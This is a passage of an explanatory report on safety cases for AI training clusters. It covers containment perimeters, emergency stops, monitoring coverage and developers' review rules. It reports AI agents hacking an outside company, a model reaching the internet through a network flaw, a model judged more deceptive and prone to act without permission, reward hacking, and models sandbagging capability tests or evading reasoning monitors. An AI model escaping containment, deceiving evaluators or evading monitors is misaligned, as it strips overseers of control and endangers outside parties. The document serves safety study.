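# Safety cases that cover a cluster of AI compute, and how changes within the cluster are reviewed

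## What is a safety case, and what does it mean for one to cover a cluster?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways write safety cases, which a regulator must approve before licensing anyone to build or run the facility. AI researchers took up the method in 2024, mainly to justify the release of a single finished model. Interest has since spread to training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

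Developers train their models on clusters, which are groups of connected computers that share networks, storage and services and run many AI jobs. One safety case for a whole cluster would have to hold for different jobs that researchers keep changing. Safety practice in older industries offers limited help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering depend on clear system boundaries and stable designs.

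### Where safety cases come from

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following specific rules of product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought that approach into question, because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case instead requires the company to explain why a particular installation, run in a particular way, is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal British use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics say they create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate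 case is very hard to write and to review.

Two 2024 papers applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, set out a procedure for building a safety case. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then described what a safety case should contain and how a company or regulator might use it. Their main example is deployment, but they add that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin a training run. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both take their definition of a safety case from these two papers.

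### The parts, in one small example

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact people can trust. They define an argument as the rule that connects the evidence and smaller claims to the larger claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, which records the system's specification, its operating context and the assumptions under which the case holds.

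Take an invented cluster, and the claim that no job on it can reach the public internet. (Real developers want to make this claim. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes network and cloud perimeters that cut an entire cluster off from the internet.)

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | No job on the cluster can reach the public internet. |
| Sub-claims | (a) The recorded list names every route out of the cluster. (b) The perimeter blocks every direct route to the internet. (c) No shared service will contact the internet on a job's behalf. (d) No job can alter the perimeter or the services. |
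| Argument | A job needs a route. If the list is complete, every route on it is closed and no job can open a new one, then no job has a route. |
| Evidence | The network configuration; scans from inside the cluster; records of attempts by strong models to break out. |
| Assumptions | Staff do not connect equipment outside the approved process. The models in the break-out tests were at least as capable as any model the cluster will run. |
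| Operating context | This cluster, in the configuration recorded on a given date, running training, evaluation and data-processing jobs. |

People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that links evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. A cluster's safety case could easily take the same shortcut with a clean network scan. A scan tests only the routes that somebody thought to try, so a clean result supports the top-level claim only if sub-claim (a) holds.

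The assumption about the models in the break-out tests is the one most likely to fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside the sandbox. Such tests provide evidence only about models roughly as strong as the testers. Buhl and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their illustrative safety case by including a buffer. The case allows for a year of better prompting and tooling and for a stated amount of further training. Once the developer has used up this allowance, it must prepare a new case.

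The example is also incomplete by Buhl and colleagues' standard. They hold that a safety case must end in a claim about outcomes, but "no job can reach the internet" is a claim about the design. Their own sketch defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer the number as an illustration and do not defend it. To get from a closed network to a claim about outcomes, the case would need further sub-claims, such as that a job cannot do serious harm inside the cluster and that nothing harmful leaves it later in the weights of a finished model. The reader is to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

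### The case and the decision

Named people authorise work by making a safety determination, a decision that is based on the safety case but separate from it. In the usual sequence that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers then receive it. A regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 also separate the case from the decision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, each with a veto over the training run.

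The distinction matters most after the decision, because a determination stands until someone withdraws it, even if the argument for it has since failed. Suppose managers approve the invented cluster on a Monday, and on Thursday an engineer adds a software mirror that fetches packages from the internet whenever a job requests one. Sub-claim (c) is now false, so the argument no longer supports the top-level claim, but the approval on file is unchanged.

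Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases makes this sort of decay likely. They argue that most of this work aims to justify a system at the moment of deployment, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who mention cases that a developer begins before building the system and updates throughout its life. It applies strongly to a cluster, which has no single moment of deployment.

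### What a cluster consists of

The chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the arithmetic of training and running models. Each host is a fairly ordinary computer with several of these chips, and a fast internal network joins the hosts so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A scheduler assigns jobs to hosts. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reported that OpenAI managed its research workloads with Kubernetes, a common open-source system, under policies that controlled who had access and which jobs were admitted. Some changes happen without a human decision. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out clusters, advertises software that automatically takes faulty hosts out of use and sends work to other hosts.

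Jobs run inside layers of isolation. OpenAI lists sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the workload from the computer it runs on, and the perimeter around the whole cluster. Jobs also use shared services such as storage, monitoring, the inference engine (the software that produces a model's output on request) and an internet cache, which keeps copies of web pages so that a model can look things up without a live connection. A weakness in one service can undo the isolation of every job that uses it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI's advice to attack every service a model could touch during training, with the internet cache as the example.

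Each job is a workload. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, lists three kinds of workload from OpenAI's research infrastructure: a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation and a data-processing task. These workloads may belong to different teams and run different models. OpenAI describes its research workloads as decentralised and frequently changing, so it builds its emergency stop into the inference engine rather than the workloads' own code.

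Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model acts during training, often by running code and using tools, so it can do damage or learn to get high scores without achieving the intended result (reward hacking) long before its release. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

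Jobs on the same cluster can differ a lot, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then worked through the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes. In mid-August, a significant number had yet to meet the strictest requirements, which OpenAI applied to its Astra models and to all cyber-related work.

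### What one case could cover

Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case applies to an individual system, whereas a safety framework is a policy that applies to all of a developer's frontier models. A cluster falls somewhere between the two in scope, and a developer can choose from at least five units for a safety case to cover.

The most familiar unit is one model. For example, the risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to "covered models". Even a single model may change while a safety case covers it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that keeps training while in use, and one of the case's four key claims is that the system will not become significantly less honest during deployment.

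A case could instead cover one training run, including all the intermediate versions of the model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and calls full safety cases an aspiration. A case could also cover a single workload, so that an evaluation or a data-processing task would need one too. Raj reports that every OpenAI research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. He does not say whether each workload needs its own case or whether hundreds may link to the same one.

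The wider units are the whole cluster and the family of runs. A family would be a set of runs similar enough for one argument to apply to all of them, for example because they share a training method, a type of task environment and an upper limit on the model's capability.

Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure that could be used to build up to the larger units. The developer first asks how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome without meaningful involvement from the others, and argues that this is improbable. Then the developer looks for ways in which interactions between subsystems could cause such an outcome. The second step grows quickly if each job on a cluster is treated as a subsystem, because 200 jobs make 19,900 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. That is too many to review one by one, so the developer has to argue instead that jobs can affect one another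 only through a few known channels, and then examine those channels.

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for separate component cases, such as one for pre-training alone, because the steps of developing a model depend on each other and a safety case's strength comes from considering the system as a whole. Their warning about interactions is fair, but one large document isn't necessarily better, since a case that describes every job in detail goes out of date whenever any job changes. An envelope argument sets limits that every job must respect, which is meant to avoid that problem while still covering the whole cluster.

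Under any of these choices, a case covers a job only if the job falls within the stated operating context, the assumptions are true of it, and the argument still holds with the job included. For example, the case does not cover a job that brings in a model far stronger than those in the break-out tests, even though the job runs on the approved cluster's hosts and behind the same perimeter.

A safety case that covers a cluster raises three questions. The first is which claims one case can establish for every job on the cluster, and which depend on the particular model or run. The second is which changes need separate review, because a cluster changes all the time and its operators need some way to tell a routine host replacement from a change like the software mirror that broke sub-claim (c). The third is how overall compliance figures can conceal a violation. If 999 jobs out of 1,000 comply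 with every rule and the last one has an open route to the internet that nobody reviewed, a dashboard would show 99.9 per cent compliance even though the cluster's top-level claim is false.

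## What have AI developers said about safety cases for training and inference?

Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI, which tightened its rules for training in several steps between August and November 2026. Its earlier rules were based on each model's capabilities. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" level, OpenAI must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

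OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which followed in 2026, has a similar starting point. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Changing a network rule or adding a shared service doesn't change a model's capabilities, so it would not trigger a capability threshold.

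### The August pause

By August, OpenAI was reviewing individual workloads that it had paused after the Hugging Face hack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. The company also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges (access that an account holds permanently) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The remaining workloads were on hold until OpenAI could migrate and upgrade their environments.

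OpenAI assessed each workload separately, but the workloads were waiting for much of the same work. If 50 workloads move to the same upgraded environment, engineers need to show only once that the environment can contain an agent, and all 50 assessments can cite the result. The order of the work suggests this kind of sharing, but OpenAI reported individual assessments, which could have shared a great deal of evidence or very little.

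OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned frontier RL run for longer, and meanwhile used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. In a safety case for the large run, results from the smaller runs would count as evidence only if behaviour carries over from one scale to the next. OpenAI itself gave a reason to doubt this in September, when it wrote of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

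Help Net Security reports that OpenAI was monitoring all RL training and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. An Astra job that needed no such monitoring on 6 August could therefore need it a few days later, even if its code, hosts and network had not changed. A review process triggered only by configuration changes would miss the new requirement.

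The new standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone added 20 per cent to the inference compute it covered. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. It said in its announcement that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training" and needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework.

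### The September guidelines

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier RL training. Its own training had stopped because a model had reached the internet during a run earlier that month. According to a Russian-language news report in The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

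OpenAI wants safety documentation before "continuing" a run. That wording covers runs that have already begun, so a team could need approval partway through as well as at the start.

The guidelines consist of technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The table below draws on accounts by The Indian Express, IT之家 and the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

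| Part | Subject | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Training environments and grading | Check datasets with AI agents and by hand. Tune graders to penalise models that exploit the environment. Analyse earlier runs. |
| Technical | Measuring alignment | Run offline alignment tests, backtests and worst-case stress tests. Track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds. |
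| Technical | Chain of thought | Keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to evade monitors that read the reasoning. |
| Technical | Containment | Attack the sandboxes, research infrastructure and perimeter repeatedly, using checkpoints from frontier runs. Store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. |
| Technical | Monitoring | Detect misaligned actions as they happen. Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. |
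| Operational | Dissent | Hold pre-mortems, in which staff suppose that the run has gone wrong and explain how. |
| Operational | Approval | Have the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Give each a veto. |
| Operational | Accountability | Hold the managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance appraisals. |
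| Operational | Stopping and undoing | Be able to pause a run and roll it back. Be able to find every later use of a misaligned model. |
| Operational | Remaining risk | Give a complete account of the risks that the safeguards leave. |
| Investigations | Incidents | Find the root cause, write a postmortem, share it inside the company and disclose it publicly. |

Some of these recommendations, such as the checks on datasets and graders, concern a particular run, while those on containment concern infrastructure that many runs share. A team starting a second run on the same cluster could reuse much of the containment evidence but would have to check its own datasets.

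Runs can also affect one another through the models they produce. IT之家 says a developer should be able to trace later uses of a model, such as generating data and grading. Suppose a checkpoint from run A grades the answers in run B, and investigators then discover that the checkpoint is misaligned. Run B has not changed, and its three approvers may have had good reasons to sign, but its safety case now relies on a bad grader. A developer that writes one case per run can catch this only if each case records which other models the run depends on.

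OpenAI advises testing containment by using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the infrastructure, but only "subject to a safety analysis", because it is risky to have a strong model try to break out. Gathering evidence for the cluster's safety case therefore adds jobs to the cluster, including some of the riskiest it runs.

thezvi favours many veto points at different levels, and would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers so that one layer of management does not hold all the veto power. He also thinks that a misalignment incident should include any attempt or intent to misbehave, even if a safeguard stopped the attempt or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This would matter for a cluster's safety case because a blocked attempt to reach the internet shows that the perimeter worked once, but also undermines any claim that the models on the cluster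 do not make such attempts.

Commentators also disagree about how safe a run has to be. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who says RL training should go ahead only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but he calls unbounded damage, such as wrecking the internet, "potentially a very different situation". A developer would have to show that interference cannot happen to meet Heelan's standard, or establish an upper limit on the damage to meet thezvi's. Such a limit is hard to establish for a cluster because its jobs share services.

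### The November rule and the stage reviews

OpenAI's 9 November post *Control Room* announced the rule mentioned above, which ties research jobs to safety cases. The rule applies to agentic inference, which means running a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task.

Accounts of the rule differ slightly in wording. Raj describes workloads as "linked to" an approved case, while The Insider writes that any task in which a model acts as an agent must have one, which sounds more like one case per task. Both are paraphrases, so neither shows whether workloads can share a case.

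If researchers started 200 agentic jobs a week and each of the three approvers named in September spent half an hour on every job, each approver would need 100 hours a week. Many jobs would therefore have to share a safety case, or people further down the organisation would have to approve most of them.

The standard that a case must meet is also uncertain. Six weeks before the rule, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices and treated full safety cases as an aspiration. The documents that researchers now link their jobs to may therefore fall well short of a nuclear operator's safety cases. They could still be useful, because anyone who doubts a job can follow the link to the argument that is supposed to cover it and check whether the job matches the argument's assumptions.

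As reported, the rule leaves out two kinds of change that matter to a cluster. The first is adding a service that runs no model, such as the software mirror that fetched packages from the internet. Adding the mirror would not require a link to a safety case, even though it makes false a claim that every linked job depends on. The second is editing a job after it has been linked. The rule would allow a researcher to link a job to a suitable case and then replace its grader or raise its network permissions, unless the edited job counts as a new workload. The rule therefore needs to define when a changed job becomes a new workload.

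On 18 November OpenAI described a further layer of review. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research, where staff train and test it in sandboxes, to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before external deployment. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access". Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the board committee's oversight. That sounds looser than the three vetoes in the September guidelines, though the two arrangements could work together, with managers clearing individual runs and the advisory group taking up the harder questions.

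The reviews at these transitions cover a model as it leaves the research environment. The research cluster stays in the first stage for as long as it operates, while its jobs, models and services change. A stage review should catch a model with a dangerous tendency as it is being released to employees. But it provides no obvious occasion to examine a new shared service inside the cluster, because adding the service doesn't move any model to a new stage.

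The same post explains why OpenAI now relies on a perimeter around the entire cluster. The company is less certain of a model's alignment during training, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI thinks that, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. The models that test the perimeter also try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests provide direct evidence about whether one job can affect another, which any safety case for a whole cluster would have to address.

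OpenAI has safeguards and tests that apply to a whole cluster, but it reviews runs, workloads and models at a given stage. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept a single safety case for a cluster.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic publishes risk reports, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described risk assessments of the company's internal training. A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm might be. A safety case must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use. The same tests could support both, but a developer could complete a risk assessment without making that argument.

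In its September 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before the external launch of any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployment. Much like OpenAI's stage reviews, these reviews cover a model and its use, and they would consider a training cluster mainly as the place where the model was made.

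Developers are also inviting outsiders to examine their training. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI promised the same. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing its first such assessments, which cover models during training and internal use, as "complementing our safety cases".

The British government has so far chosen to advise. AISI published its post on best practice on 12 October, three weeks after the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. It does not seek to mandate requirements, but hopes that shared best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

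AISI has backed safety cases in its research. In a paper for the institute, also titled *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving argue that the method can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading developers made in 2024. They acknowledge open research questions about how to construct and use the cases.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could set a common standard for safety cases in training, which would have to specify what a single case may cover.

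### A list of safeguards is not yet an argument

Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases lack arguments closely fits OpenAI's guidelines, although they published it in March 2026, six months before the guidelines. OpenAI mostly recommends actions, such as testing alignment, attacking the sandbox and obtaining three approvals. A team could do all of these without explaining why the results show that its run is safe enough on its particular cluster.

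thezvi reaches a similar judgement. He does not think that following every recommendation would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of known risks leaves out those that nobody has thought of. Yet he still supports the guidelines, and expects that a developer that fully implemented them would be "miles ahead" of current practice. This is probably the best reply to Feakins and colleagues as well. A team cannot write a convincing argument without evidence, and the guidelines at least tell it what evidence to collect. OpenAI presents them as initial guidelines for what should be part of a safety case, which leaves the reasoning still to be written.

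The other main complaint from Feakins and colleagues, about the focus on deployment, applies less now that OpenAI asks for documentation before training continues and holds a review between stages. It still applies between reviews, when somebody has to notice if a previously approved argument no longer matches the cluster.

A related difficulty arises earlier, when a team decides what its case is about. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system, which usually consists of the parts of the world the designer controls, and its environment, which is everything else. A boundary that is too small leaves out some risks the designer is responsible for, while one that is too large makes the designer answer for risks beyond its control.

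A safety case that covered only a training job's own code would leave out the internet cache and the inference engine, although both can undo the job's isolation. A case for the whole cluster would include them, but it would also make its author responsible for other teams' jobs, which the author may not control. It therefore makes sense for someone with authority over the whole cluster, such as the head of infrastructure, to write the cluster's case, and for individual research teams to be responsible for what is specific to their own runs.

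Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, adds that engineers usually restrict a safety argument to harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use. That restriction is hard to keep on a training cluster if the model is a possible adversary inside the boundary, and OpenAI's containment tests assume that a model in training might try to escape. Long argues more generally that applying safety engineering to highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems studied in agent foundations, a field concerned with the basic theory of goal-directed systems.

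### Westover's case against relying on safety cases

Westover (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He criticizes a scheme in which a company must, before deploying a model, convince outside auditors that it will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if the auditors are not convinced.

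His central argument is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so safety cases will rest on "unprincipled judgements" and will be confusing and controversial. Because companies will also be under great pressure to continue, he expects the cases to be accepted and the companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

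Westover worries that risk assessments will fail to produce strong positive evidence of danger even when the danger is high. They would not need to produce any if the developer had to show that the model is safe, because ignorance about the model would then count against it. But this safeguard depends on how reviewers apply it. Reviewers who have no clear method and are under pressure to approve may come to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

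Recent evidence on how companies behave under such pressure is mixed. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August. In September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to thezvi, was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without asking permission. Both decisions show that a developer can stop when stopping is costly, but in both cases OpenAI had alarming evidence (a serious hack and poor test results). Westover's argument concerns the harder case, in which a dangerous model has passed its tests. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, stopping such a model would fall to the company's own managers, who face more commercial pressure than the outside auditors Westover has in mind.

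His objection also applies more strongly to some claims than to others. No established discipline can determine whether a model has good intentions, but network engineers know how to investigate whether a job can open a connection to the internet, even if a sufficiently capable model might find a route they missed. A cluster's safety case would therefore depend less on unprincipled judgement if it relied mainly on containment than if it relied on alignment. This advantage will shrink as models become better at finding weaknesses, because engineers will then have to judge how much more capable a model is than the ones they used as testers.

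Westover argues that the scheme would be inadequate even if risk assessment were perfect. He imagines a magic box that correctly shows whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. If a company used the box only before deployment, thieves could still steal its algorithms and might build and deploy the dangerous model themselves. He compares waiting for the box's warning to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

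Safety cases for training avoid part of this objection, since they can stop a run before a finished model exists. A cluster's safety case could address theft by widening its scope to include stolen weights and algorithms among the outcomes it must rule out. It would then need evidence about intruders as well as about models trying to escape. Westover points to the poor state of AI companies' security, which suggests that an honest case of this kind would be difficult to make today.

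He also warns that the scheme would discourage companies from running models on tasks where the models might behave badly, such as cyber evaluations, leaving people less aware of what the models can do. This concern applies to OpenAI's November rule, which covers evaluations that use agents. If a team has to wait weeks for approval of a risky test, it may run a less risky one instead. OpenAI's decision in August to migrate safety and alignment work first is one way to reduce this problem.

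As a stopgap, Westover would prefer domestic regulation that slows AI research directly. His suggestions include barring companies from using models made in the last six months for AI research and development, barring any model made after January 2026 from that use, and limiting the computing power used for such research, perhaps to zero or to 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026. An inspector could check compliance with any of these without judging whether an argument is convincing. However, they would stop safe research along with dangerous research. A limit on computing power also would not restrict what the permitted jobs do, so a cluster that stayed within it would still need some account of why those jobs are safe. Westover considers risk assessment important for setting the pace of AI development and wants a mature science of it, but he does not think companies should continue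 at full speed while they wait for one.

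## Which safety claims can a whole cluster share?

One safety case can cover hundreds of different jobs only if its argument applies to all of them, including jobs that nobody has written yet. An envelope argument does this by combining a general rule with a check on each job:

- Rule: for every workload w, if w meets conditions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, then safety claim S holds for w.
- Check: workload a meets C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ.
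- Conclusion: S holds for a.

The conclusion follows if the rule is true and the workload meets the rule's conditions. The developer argues for the rule once, in the cluster's safety case, so a reviewer approving a new workload only has to establish that it meets the conditions.

OpenAI's emergency stop could support a claim shared across a cluster. As Raj describes it, each research job requests an ID from the central Control Room service and sends that ID to the inference engine whenever it needs output from a model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a stop order, the job can get no more output once 35 seconds have passed. The shared claim would be that a stop order ends model output within 35 seconds for every workload that gets all its model output from this engine. A reviewer would check that a new job has no other source of output, such as a copy of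 the model running inside its own code. The 35 seconds has to be a maximum because the claim covers every workload. The claim is also narrow, since a program that the model launched before the stop order might keep running.

Choosing the conditions involves a trade-off. If one of them were "the model has no harmful intentions", the rule would be easy to defend, but nobody could carry out the check. If the only condition were that the job has an ID, the check would take a second and the rule would be false. For the claim that no job can reach the internet, a developer might choose these four:

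- C₁: The job's model scores no higher on a stated set of hacking tests than the models that tried to break out.
- C₂: The job can contact only services on the approved list.
- C₃: The job runs in an approved version of the sandbox.
- C₄: The job has no administrator privileges.

A reviewer can look up the last three conditions in the job's configuration. Checking C₁ takes more work because someone has to run the hacking tests. A model that deliberately did badly on those tests would appear to meet C₁.

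### Testing the worst permitted job

The developer can't test every job the envelope permits, so it needs a reason to think a few tests are enough. Suppose a job's risk never falls when its model becomes more capable, when it runs for longer or when it gains access to another approved service. Then no permitted job is riskier than one with the strongest permitted model, the longest permitted run and every approved service. In symbols, if r is the risk and each quantity xᵢ may not exceed its limit Lᵢ, then r(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ r(L₁, …, Lₙ). Evidence that the risk of this job is acceptable therefore supports the rule for every job in the envelope.

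Testers have to reach all the limits at the same time. If a team tests its strongest model with one service, and then a weak model with every service, it has reached both limits separately but hasn't tested the strongest model with every service.

The assumption that risk rises steadily can also be wrong. A more capable model may be better at ignoring malicious instructions planted in a web page, so a weaker permitted model could be more dangerous. If the developer doesn't know which end of the range is worse for k of its conditions, it has to test 2ᵏ combinations of extremes, or 1,024 when k is ten. Even those tests would miss a risk that peaks in the middle of a range, such as when a model is capable enough to find a flaw but too weak to understand what exploiting it would do.

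Testing typical jobs is much easier, but it supports the rule much less. Suppose a cluster ran 1,000 jobs last month, two of them at the worst corner. A random sample of 100 jobs would miss both about 81 per cent of the time. The sample would fairly represent the average job, but the rule covers every job, including next month's. If researchers start using a stronger model that the envelope already permits, 50 of next month's jobs might be at the corner.

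Even a test at the corner can miss rare failures. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, on problems that are too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. If 3,000 independent break-out attempts all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. On a cluster with a million comparable attempts a month, this test result would be compatible with nearly 1,000 escapes a month. The developer therefore also needs an argument from the design, such as that the perimeter has no open route whatever a job does, and can use break-out attempts to look for mistakes in that argument.

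### What each claim attaches to

An envelope argument works best for claims that depend mainly on things the jobs share. Other claims depend on the particular model or on how a team trained it, so evidence about one job is weak evidence about another. The table lists the natural unit for each kind of claim, which is the smallest thing that contains most of what makes the claim true.

| Claim | Natural unit | What jobs can share | What a new run or model still needs |
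|---|---|---|---|
| No job can reach the public internet | Cluster | The perimeter, the list of routes and the break-out tests | Proof that the job meets the network conditions and that its model is no stronger than the testers |
| Nobody can take model weights without permission | Mostly the cluster | Protected storage, account controls and limits on outgoing data | Proof that its checkpoints stay in the protected storage; a list of who may copy them |
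| Operators can stop a model's output | Inference engine | The stop mechanism and its tests | Proof that all of the job's model output comes from that engine |
| Monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour | Workload and its monitor | The system that collects and stores transcripts | Tests of how well this monitor catches this model on this kind of task |
| Training does not reward cheating | Training run | Tools for inspecting datasets and graders | Inspection of the run's own tasks and graders |
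| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Checkpoint and its tools | The set of tests | Results for this checkpoint, with the tools it will have |
| The model is honest and does not pursue harmful aims | Checkpoint and its training method | The general argument for the training method | Evidence that the method worked this time |
| Jobs cannot cause harm together | All jobs that can affect one another | Limits on shared services and on totals | Proof that the limits still hold with the new job included |

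A whole cluster can share a network containment claim because every job sits behind the same perimeter, but a single flaw in that perimeter can make the claim false for every job. In September, an OpenAI model reached the internet through a flaw in the network configuration, which led the company to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If each run had been contained independently, OpenAI might have been able to stop only the affected run, though it would have had many more perimeters to check.

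Most evidence about the security of weights also concerns the cluster, since checkpoints pass through shared storage and networks. The exceptions involve people who have a legitimate reason to handle a particular model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives outside assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs it. A claim about weight security therefore has to cover the assessors' accounts. It also has to limit how valuable the weights may be, because a stronger model attracts better-equipped thieves, and existing protection may not stop them.

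Monitoring is easier to misjudge, because a developer can measure its coverage across the whole cluster. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that a monitor reads about 99.9 per cent of the traffic from its internal coding agents, with a delay of about 30 minutes. A safety case would also need an estimate of how much of the misbehaviour in that traffic the monitor recognises. Suppose a monitor with the same coverage recognises 90 per cent of the serious misbehaviour in what it reads, so that it catches about 90 per cent overall. If a new model misbehaves in less familiar ways and the recognition rate drops to 60 per cent, the monitor will catch only about 60 per cent overall, even though its coverage is still 99.9 per cent.

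The same article, which reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, explains how this can happen. A new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, but the monitor's rules are still based on the old model until someone updates them. A developer can therefore reuse its evidence that transcripts arrive complete, but it must retest the monitor on each new model.

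Evidence of alignment belongs mainly to a checkpoint, although runs can share part of the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where the division might fall. Debate is a training method in which copies of a model argue against each other in front of a judge. The sketch rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game. This is a fact about one model, which the developer has to test.
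- Good performance in the game implies that the system is mostly honest. This concerns the method, so every run that uses debate in the same way could cite the same argument for it, if anyone finds a convincing one.
- The system will not become significantly less honest during deployment. This depends on the further training that the particular model receives.
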